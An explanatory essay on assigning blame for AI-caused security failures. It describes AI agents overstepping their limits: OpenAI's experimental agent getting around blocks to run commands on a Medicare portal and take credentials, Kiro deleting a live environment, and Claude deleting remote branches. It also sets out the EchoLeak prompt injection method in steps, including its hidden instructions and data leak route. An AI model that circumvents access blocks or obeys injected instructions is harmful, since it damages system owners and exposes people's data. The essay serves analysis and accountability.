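# Who is responsible when an AI system causes a security failure: user, model, application or system design

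## The parts of an AI application and what it means to blame one

An AI application is a software product that joins one or more trained models to instructions, tools and data. Companies give such products access to mailboxes, files and sometimes the accounts that run their computers. A security failure is an event in which an AI system accesses, exposes, alters or destroys data or computers without authorization. Attackers often provoke these failures, but they can also happen without an attacker. In June 2026, an OpenAI system assigned to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website after it ran into blocks, according to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*.

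When an AI system causes a security failure, people tend to blame one of four things: the system's users or operators, the model, the application around the model, or the design of the whole system, which can be unsafe even when every part works as its maker intended. People can disagree about which to blame for the same failure, and knowing what the parts are and who controls each one helps explain why.

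### From a request to its effect

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to summarise the week's mail about a project. Her request is a small part of what the model receives. The software around the model, called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), adds a system prompt before her request, with standing instructions on how the assistant should behave. The harness also searches her mailbox and shared files for passages that look relevant and adds them, a step called retrieval. The model receives all of this as one long text and returns another text.

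That output may be an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a search, open a file or send a message. The model cannot do these things itself. The harness carries out the call if its checks allow it, then returns the result to the model as text. An agent is a system that repeats this loop over several steps, choosing each step based on the last result. A trace is the ordered record of one run, with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that voluntary incident databases usually lack the chain of thought, though it could help explain how an attack succeeded.

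Four roles go with these parts. The developer trains the model. The builder assembles the application and decides what the model may read and do. The deployer is the organisation that runs the application and gives it accounts and data. The user sets the task. One company can hold several of these roles, but in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, they were split between different parties. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4 and lists the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history among the sources Copilot searched.

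| Part | Who controls it | In Copilot, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| User's task | User | An employee's question |
| System prompt | Builder | Microsoft's standing instructions |
| Retrieved material | Builder and deployer choose the sources; whoever writes the material chooses the words | The employer's files, chats and mail, including mail from strangers |
| Model | Developer trains it; builder selects it | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
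| Harness | Builder | Microsoft's retrieval, classifiers and filters |
| Tools and permissions | Builder offers them; deployer grants them | Read access to whatever the employee could read |
| Effect | Whatever program receives the output | The program that displayed the answer |

Strangers can write some of the material the system retrieves, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from the user. According to Microsoft (2025), the application joins the outside text to the user's prompt, and the model may misread part of the combined text as instructions. The hidden instructions can be in a web page, a shared document or a plain text file. Older software has a similar problem when a database mistakes a customer's input for a command, but programmers can require that input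 to follow a strict format. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that ordinary language has no such format to enforce.

### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a security start-up, found a chain of weaknesses in Copilot and named it EchoLeak. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Aim's technology chief, Adir Gruss, told Goldman (2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*) that the company's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot worked. They found that an outsider with no access to Copilot could email an employee and get private data back.

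The researchers phrased the email's instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Microsoft ran a classifier, a program that sorts incoming text into suspicious and harmless, to catch injections, but it let this one through. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, retrieval would pick up the email, which the researchers had written to match many everyday topics, along with other material. The model would then follow the email's instructions to take the most sensitive item it had been given and place it inside a web address in the answer.

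Copilot had a filter to remove outside links from answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The link was to an image, so the program displaying the answer tried to load it without waiting for a click, in a request that included the secret. The last barrier was a list of approved sites from which images could load. A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request, and the data went out through that service. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

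Aim called this a "zero-click" attack. The term is accurate in that nobody had to open the email or follow a link, but somebody did have to use Copilot. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, while Reddy and Gujral assume the victim uses it at least occasionally. Their assumption fits Ravia's account of retrieval better.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and deployed a repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on June 11. Gruss thought five months was on the very high side and attributed part of the delay to the problem's novelty. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "none". So when Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known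 use of a prompt injection to extract data from a production system, they mean the researchers' own demonstration. The general method was not new either. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI security, counted it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

### Four answers from the same facts

A customer that switched on Copilot let it read a mailbox that anyone could email. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at Forrester, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers will find a way to exploit any assistant with that sort of access. Gruss said that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk. It is hard to establish whether they could have changed it, because Aim has given two answers. Ravia's disclosure states that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*,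 an undated set of questions and answers, says that organisations could tag sensitive data or configure Copilot to ignore external email.

Microsoft's pages tend to support the disclosure. In July 2025 Microsoft described a control, still in preview, that kept documents with certain sensitivity labels out of Copilot's answers. That might have reduced what an attacker could take, but it is not clear that it would have kept the stranger's email out. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a setting that would, with a preview from June 2026 and general release planned for June 2027. It is off unless an administrator turns it on. However, Reddy and Gujral mention reports that the 2025 patches already added some options of this kind. The employee asked a normal question, and it seems more likely than not that a customer in early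 2025 had no adequate setting to change, short of not using the product on that mailbox.

The model is the next candidate for blame, since it treated a stranger's sentence as an instruction. Ravia says the skill that makes GPT-4 good at business tasks also makes it good at following an attacker's complicated instructions. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix might come from models that better distinguish instructions from data, but that it might equally come from guardrails in the applications. It would help to know whether a different model, given the same input, would have ignored the email, but neither Aim's disclosure nor Microsoft's post reports such a comparison. Microsoft describes the risk as inherent in modern language models. If that is right, the complaint is less about GPT-4 than about using any such model for this job.

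Then there is the application. The classifier, the link filter and the list of approved sites all belonged to Microsoft, and all of them failed. The catalogue entry lists Copilot as the affected product and puts the flaw in a class for software that fails to neutralise dangerous elements in output before another component uses it. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because Microsoft assigned the entry itself, in a catalogue organised by product. More telling is the standard that Microsoft sets out in its post of July 2025. The company writes there that it does not count on blocking every injection and designs its systems so that a successful one does customers no harm. By that standard a model that follows a hidden instruction is an expected event, and the leak falls to the layers around it. (The post came after the repair, so it is poor evidence of what Copilot's engineers had in mind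 when they built it.)

Someone who blames the design will say that better filters don't fix the underlying problem, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": a system with access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Each of these is useful, and people want all three. Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation between outside mail and internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak, though they acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June, concerns another command injection that let an unauthorized attacker obtain information through Copilot. One later flaw in the same broad class is only modest evidence for the design view that patching individual routes does not remove the danger.

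All four answers pass the most natural test, because each names a but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. Disconnecting the mailbox, substituting a model that ignores the email, fixing the filters or keeping the two kinds of text apart would each have made the demonstration fail. In July 2026 Microsoft's *Prompt injection protection for email* (2026) announced that the company's mail security service would detect injections in messages and quarantine the clearest cases. Had this protection existed in January 2025, it might have stopped Aim's email from reaching the mailbox, so its absence was arguably a cause as well. Every new safeguard adds another candidate, which suggests that passing the test is weak grounds for blame.

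Deciding whether to blame the model or the application would require facts that are not public. Microsoft has a technique called Spotlighting, which marks outside text and tells the model not to obey anything inside the marks. If Copilot marked Aim's email this way and the model obeyed it anyway, much of the fault seems to be the model's, but if the harness inserted the email unmarked, the fault seems to be the builder's. Aim released the crucial wording of its email and described the result, but it did not publish the full text that Copilot assembled, the system prompt or any chain of thought, and its team did not know how the retrieval engine worked. Such records matter less for judging the user and the system design. The user's responsibility depends on what a customer could have switched off, which is a matter of product history, and whether the design was acceptable is partly a judgement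 about how much usefulness to give up for safety.

### What happened, what caused it, who must answer for it

Much of the disagreement about blame comes from treating three questions as one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) separates what a system did, why it did it, and who or what is responsible. In its invented example, a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorized transaction. Nobody in the example disputes that this happened, but the cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the data store the assistant retrieves from, a prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. The firm has the logs, the model's provider can examine the model itself, and an outside regulator sees only the outputs, so three honest investigators may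 reach different conclusions with different levels of confidence.

For EchoLeak, even the first question is only partly settled. It is well documented that the researchers got the attack to work. Microsoft concluded that nobody else had used it, but outsiders have little means of checking this because a victim would not have noticed the attack.

The cause one identifies also depends on why one is looking for it. Ezell and colleagues classify a prompt injection that sends a user's data to a third party as both a fault of the system, because it did not clean its input well enough, and a fault of its surroundings, because a web page contained malicious text. They accept this overlap because they want to find something that somebody can correct. That is a sensible way to prevent the next incident, but it does not settle who should pay for this one, since the cheapest part to repair may belong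 to a party that did nothing wrong.

Accountability, the duty to explain a failure and bear its consequences, may fall on someone who did not cause it. In a real attack, the clearest wrongdoer would be the sender of the email, whom the victim may never identify. Among the remaining parties, accountability depends as much on contracts and promises as on which part technically failed. Microsoft's documentation says the company assumes operational responsibility for the whole application in finished services such as Copilot, including management of the model. When a customer builds its own product on Microsoft's AI platform, Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration. So a customer hit by EchoLeak could have taken its complaint to Microsoft even if GPT-4 had been entirely at fault, while a customer that had built its own assistant would have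 had to answer for part of the failure if that assistant followed the same emailed instruction. Operational responsibility is not legal liability, though, and a court could divide the loss differently.

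## The view that whoever uses or runs the system is responsible

The case for blaming the user or the deployer starts with the choices they make. A business that puts an AI agent to work sets its goal, gives it the passwords and keeps whatever time or money it saves. The business could have given the agent a copy of the data to work on, or not used it. The people whose records leak had none of these choices. The developer made a model capable of deleting files, but the business gave it access to the company's files.

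Another argument concerns incentives and comes from agency law, which covers people or companies (agents, such as employees or brokers) that act on behalf of others (principals). Dalley writes in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets principals act through agents but stops them from escaping the consequences of their choices by doing so. Desai and Riedl (2026) write in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that if principals could keep profitable contracts and disown bad ones, nobody could safely rely on an agent. Similarly, a company that keeps the savings from a fast, unsupervised AI agent but can disown its accidents seems to have little reason to limit what the agent can access.

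### Software as an instrument

American agency law treats an AI agent as a tool of whoever uses it, even when it does work an employee might do, such as booking travel or repairing code. The main reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent, and a person is something that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. That definition includes companies but not computer programs, so a program is an instrumentality of whoever uses it.

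DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that agency law gives a user no more of an excuse for a malfunctioning program than for a faulty fax machine, even if neither the program's designer nor its user expected the malfunction. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for a wrong an employee commits on a "frolic", a pursuit of the employee's own outside the job, but a program can't go on a frolic. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, applies the same idea to electronic deals. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Act covers "electronic agents", programs that act or respond without a person reviewing each step, and its official commentary describes them as tools of the people who use them.

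Neither document rules out a change. The Restatement's comment classes programs as instrumentalities "at present". The commentary to the Act accepts that courts may read the Act's definition differently once programs can act autonomously, and an AI agent that picks its own next step arguably does so already. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* argues that the law should recognise truly autonomous systems as persons. A change might not help victims, though. If an AI agent counted as a legal agent, the company using it could try the frolic defence and argue that nobody had asked the agent to break into a stranger's computer. The agent itself would probably have no money to pay the victim.

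Under the instrument idea, a court can count the system's act as the user's, but that doesn't establish that the user was careless or that nobody else should pay. The owner of a fax machine that catches fire, for example, may have a good claim against the manufacturer. The Act also deals with transactions, whereas a leak or a deletion is more often a question of negligence, where it matters what precautions a sensible person would have taken. Desai and Riedl agree that AI agents are "fundamentally software", but they draw a lesson mostly about engineering. They would limit an AI agent through the fixed interfaces it uses to request services from other programs, because the penalties and rewards that discipline a human agent don't work on software.

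### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada tried to separate itself from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

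Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. (California's AB 316 now bars a related defence, that an AI caused the harm autonomously.)

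Air Canada gave Rivers no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, so the fault could have been in a model, its instructions or an outdated page that it searched. Rivers could still decide who had to pay, because he did not have to find out why the chatbot was wrong. This is a strength of the view, since a victim can rarely look inside the system.

The decision is narrow, however. Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not that a business answers for every mistake its software makes. The airline had also hardly argued its side, and the case was about bad advice rather than a security failure. It supports holding the deployer, Air Canada, responsible, but if anything it counts against blaming the user, Moffatt, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

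Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract with its passengers, but that defence failed too because the airline never produced the relevant part. Contract terms can still shift responsibility before anything goes wrong. If a supplier sells an AI tool on terms that make the business customer answer for its mistakes, a customer that signs has agreed to carry that risk. But such a term mainly divides the loss between the two companies. A stranger whose data leaks has signed neither company's terms, and the clause is no evidence of what caused the leak. The business customer may not even have access to the records needed to determine whether it was at fault.

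### The Kiro outage

Amazon blamed "user error" for an incident involving its own staff. In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the interruption lasted 13 hours and the newspaper's sources were four unnamed people familiar with the matter. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* says the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a source who said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and cites a senior employee who claimed there had been at least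 two such outages.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role, meaning a set of permissions, had the wrong settings, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. Amazon also said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had asked about it, and that the claim of a second outage was entirely false.

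Both accounts of the main incident could be true. The deletion presumably would not have happened if the role had been narrower or if the agent had chosen a smaller repair. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that an AI agent made this one. It would help to know how often engineers or ordinary scripts with the same permissions delete a working environment. If they almost never do, Amazon's comparison with other tools is much less persuasive.

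The public evidence can't settle this. TechRadar writes that Amazon never shared its internal report, so the public has only a company statement and the anonymous accounts that contradict it, without a record of Kiro's run or a copy of the role's settings. Amazon has an interest in defending Kiro because it sells the tool. Gizmodo reports that the company had steered engineers towards Kiro when they would apparently have preferred other tools, so some employees may have had a grievance.

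It also matters who "the user" was. Amazon did not say whether the engineer who started Kiro had set up the faulty role or inherited it from a colleague. To an outsider the distinction hardly matters, because Amazon built the tool, deployed it and employed the engineer, so "user error" only moves the blame from its product to its staff. Staff may not have been entirely free to decline the tool either, since Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a management goal of 80 percent weekly use. Amazon's fixes included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw a problem in its procedures as well as in one person's settings. In a separate dispute over outages of its shopping site, Amazon wrote that its systems had let a team's user error have "broader impact than it should have".

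### The moral crumple zone

Amazon's explanation follows a pattern familiar to people who study accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

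One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that news coverage concentrated on human error and gave much less attention to the people who had designed the control room or put off repairs.

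Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, is closer to the problem with AI agents. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they mishandled an aircraft they could have recovered. Elish explains that under the certification rules an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which leaves only the pilot to blame if the handover goes badly.

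Elish sets out some of the limits of the moral crumple zone herself. She is writing about how the public perceives blame, not about legal liability, and the operator isn't always blamed. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiry had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer. A moral crumple zone is therefore a reason to check how much control the operator had, not proof that the operator was innocent. The facts needed for that check are missing in Kiro's case.

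### How much control a permission prompt gives

In its standard mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In principle, this gave users the final decision on every risky step, but they nearly always said yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97%.

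A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. An experiment described in Anthropic's August post provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was studying its own product and used the results to justify replacing the prompts. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so real users may be more careful. Even so, it would be hard to treat a click on "approve" as good evidence that the user controlled what happened next. Much as with the autopilot's handover, the prompt makes the outcome look like the user's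 decision.

The best reply is that the important decisions come before any permission prompt, when someone chooses which credentials the agent holds, which systems it can reach and whether it has to ask at all. Users do make such choices, often loosely. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% that allow any command and another 43% with rules it considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and one way to bypass them is a setting with "dangerously" in its name. A user who turns that setting on while the agent can reach a live database has little ground for complaint if the agent deletes the database.

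People who switch off permission prompts are not always choosing freely, because too many prompts drive them to it. Anthropic reports that one customer, Gusto, moved to a different mode because "permission fatigue" was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. In a company, an administrator may grant the credentials, rather than the employee who types the request. The argument for holding the customer responsible also fails in a case like EchoLeak, where the customer probably had no adequate setting to change.

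A user who grants an agent broad access has not agreed to everything it might do with that access. Desai and Riedl describe a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a distant office by nine the next morning, without saying how. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because an assistant could reasonably believe that the boss would accept it. Anthropic gives a harder example, adapted from its incident log. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code project, and Claude issued a command to delete branches on a remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A careful human assistant would probably have asked first, and Anthropic attributes such incidents to an overeager model.

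Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless someone had set a different default. In this mode, an automated classifier decides whether to allow riskier actions in the user's place. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers, but in an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user said as consent. The user has not approved such an action in any ordinary sense, though they may have chosen the credentials that made it possible.

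## The view that the model's developer is responsible

A user who never approved a deletion, and had no reason to expect one, may ask why the model attempted it. People who blame the developer attribute the attempt to training. A model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations, come from the text and practice tasks the developer trains it on and the results the developer rewards. Suppose a developer scores a model on research tasks only by whether it reports the right figure. A run that finds the figure in a published table and a run that gets it by bypassing a login page both score full marks, so training makes both kinds of behaviour more likely. The developer may not want the second kind, but only the developer can notice it during training and score it down.

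The developer mostly shapes these tendencies, though builders have some influence. Builders steer a model with a system prompt, and some can train it further on their own examples. But they start from a model whose original training they did not choose and usually cannot inspect. A system prompt instruction to respect access controls also works only as well as the developer has trained the model to follow such instructions.

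If a thousand companies build on a model that tends to work around refusals, all thousand products inherit that tendency, whereas a faulty link filter like Copilot's affects one company's product. Each company could add its own check, but each would have to discover the problem separately, and some wouldn't. The developer can retrain the model, which helps every company that adopts the new version.

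Retraining may only make a behaviour rarer, which weakens this part of the argument. Some flaws, perhaps including prompt injection, may have no known fix. If every developer's model has the same flaw, it is hard to say that one developer trained its model badly, but one can still say that the developer should not have sold the model for work where the flaw is dangerous.

The argument is most persuasive when harm follows an ordinary task. EchoLeak required someone to write a malicious email, and Amazon could at least attribute the Kiro outage to a role with the wrong permissions. If a user asks a harmless question and the system breaks into a computer without anyone having planted an instruction, there is no attacker to blame and little case against the user. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, now treats this as a separate danger. The Straits Times' *Australia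 warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that the agency's annual threat report, released in October 2026, lists "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" among new threats. There had recently been such a case in Australia.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures. In June 2026, OpenAI asked one of its models to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. No customer had asked for this. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it draws such tasks from a broad collection of research questions to train its models to find and interpret public information. OpenAI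 did not intend to release the experimental model, which ran without the full set of safeguards in the company's public products.

The agent first tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body, and failed to get at its non-public data. It then turned to the Medicare portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian eastern time, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. (Other reports say June 18, which was the date in the United States.)

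The incident seems to have begun with routine requests for statistics. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. That description could cover anything from an error message to an explicit prohibition. The difference matters because ignoring a clear prohibition is better evidence of a bad disposition than treating an error as a problem to solve.

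OpenAI has given two accounts of what the agent accessed. In an email to Services Australia on September 10, it wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. But in a statement from the end of the month, quoted by IT-Online, OpenAI said the model ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the discrepancy still matters because credentials from one system can sometimes open another. In both accounts, OpenAI said it had found no access to patient records.

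The later statement also covers three other bodies. Marles had at first called the contact with all three "entirely normal". At the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the material they reached should have been accessible. In New South Wales, a public crime-mapping tool returned configuration data and logs to the agents. OpenAI says the material they downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public.

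OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July, which led the company to review its earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at an address for public tip-offs, and the agency's staff saw the message the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email, and Albanese announced the breach on September 24. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

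Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on October 6. He apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the breach accidental and "not super-sophisticated", and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things nobody intended. Kwon also said OpenAI now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to make models behave as people intend. The week before the hearing, OpenAI had notified New South Wales of a further hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

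Kwon told the committee that OpenAI's models had accessed the websites in ways "they were not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Eight days earlier, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company had written that the models did so in ways "they were not authorised to". Kwon's wording is slightly softer, because an agent takes many harmless steps that nobody directed, whereas the complaint is about entering a server without authorization. The difference may only be loose phrasing.

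Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed, which helps the developer view more than the apology does. Only the developer was looking, so no one else could have given a warning. Anthropic was in a similar position. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had searched its own records and found no unauthorized contact with Australian government systems. Outsiders mostly have to take such statements on trust. But this argument is about the duty to search and report, and doesn't establish what caused the intrusion.

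On November 10 the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its agencies and accepted all of them. One is for officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the offence would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" if the company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. That is close to the developer view, but so far officials have only been asked to study it. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported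 a crime.

The government did not publish the review itself, so outsiders can't see how much of the failure the agencies attributed to the model, OpenAI's test arrangements and the portal. The portal was an old system that ran a stranger's commands, and Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese had promised in September to look into why government systems failed to detect the intrusion. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for the portal's data to move to a newer platform.

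OpenAI should almost certainly answer for the intrusion, but the case gives only limited support to the developer view, because OpenAI not only trained the model but also built the application around it, ran it and set the task. Anyone who blames the user, the builder or the deployer would therefore also blame OpenAI. If a customer had run the same model on the same question, with the same open internet connection, one would have to decide how much of the fault lay in OpenAI's training and how much in the customer's decision to give an experimental agent access to live websites.

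### The AI Security Institute's test runs

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, come a little closer to isolating the developer's contribution, because the developers did not run them. In 122 runs in July 2026, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. All 19 occurred in 10 runs, about 8% of the total.

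The institute ran these tests with safeguards switched off, which helps the developer view because behaviour that appears without the outer protections is better evidence of what training produced. But each run also depended on a task, a set of tools and a harness, so the results don't reflect training alone. The difference between 17 actions and two also doesn't establish that Anthropic's model is eight times worse, because a few bad runs can produce most of the actions. A fair comparison would need both models to attempt the same tasks the same number of times under the same harness.

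The 8% figure comes from a test without safeguards, so it does not estimate how often a product on sale would do such a thing. Paying customers normally get the model with safeguards on, which might have stopped some or all of the 19 actions, but the test cannot show how many. The test condition is still realistic, since OpenAI was running a model without its full safeguards when the agent got into the Medicare portal.

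The results also make it harder to treat the problem as one company's mistake. Two competing developers' models took unsanctioned actions in the institute's runs, and according to the Straits Times report of Kwon's testimony, Google's Gemini had hacked several systems by guessing login details. Developers could be training their models in similar ways and have the same thing to correct. It may also be that any system good enough at hard tasks will sometimes take such actions, in which case much more depends on where people choose to use it.

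### How much a developer can be expected to prevent

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer can't list all the ways customers will use it, and it is unclear what standard would make the model defective. Even breaking into computers is a legitimate job for some customers. Companies employ penetration testers to attack their own systems and report the weaknesses, and Services Australia used testers of this kind to confirm the flaw that OpenAI had reported. Their commands might look much like the agent's, but the testers had permission, and a developer often can't check whether its customer has it.

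This is a good reason not to demand that developers train out every ability to hack. It is a much weaker defense of OpenAI in the Medicare case, because nothing in a question about spending on skin medicines suggests permission to attack a server. A developer can train a model to stop, or at least ask, when a task seems to require access that nobody has given it, without foreseeing every use of the model.

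Developers can also object that other people add the tools and remove the safeguards. For example, someone else may have given the model access to a command line and a set of passwords. If a customer switches off a protection the developer supplied, much of the responsibility for the predictable results seems to move to the customer. How much moves depends partly on whether the developer expected customers to do this. Anthropic gives fair warning in the name of the Claude Code setting that bypasses permission checks, but it also knows how often users bypass them, so it could hardly call the practice unforeseeable.

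An attacker's involvement also reduces the developer's share of the responsibility. In EchoLeak, the harmful instruction came from outside, and GPT-4's developer did not choose the email or the mailbox. But developers know that such emails will come, so a model that easily follows them is still a worse product than one that rarely does. The objection is strongest where the developer has warned its customers and no competitor has solved the problem. It does not apply to the Medicare case, where OpenAI's account includes no attacker and the company wrote the task.

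Developers also reply more broadly that protection should come from the deployed system, which should be safe even when the model misbehaves. Microsoft takes this position on prompt injection, and OpenAI's repairs after the Medicare breach follow the same logic. Without changing the models themselves, OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, supplied stored copies of web pages and expanded the monitoring that alerts staff. Kwon also advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, since other people might send agents to attack them on purpose.

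This is sound engineering advice, because a network block works whatever the model tends to do, while training can only make a behaviour less likely. The developer's training still matters, though, because the outer layers fail too. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier misses 17% of overeager actions, so a model that attempts 100 of them will complete about 17. If training reduces the attempts to 10, the model will complete about two, with no change to the builder's filter.

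The reply also assumes that builders know what they are protecting against. Until late September, a company planning a research agent could not have learned from OpenAI's public statements that one of OpenAI's experimental models had entered a government server while working on a question about skin medicines. OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell even the agency that ran the server. Developers who want builders and deployers to supply the protection have to tell them promptly how the models behave without it.

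## The view that the application's builder is responsible

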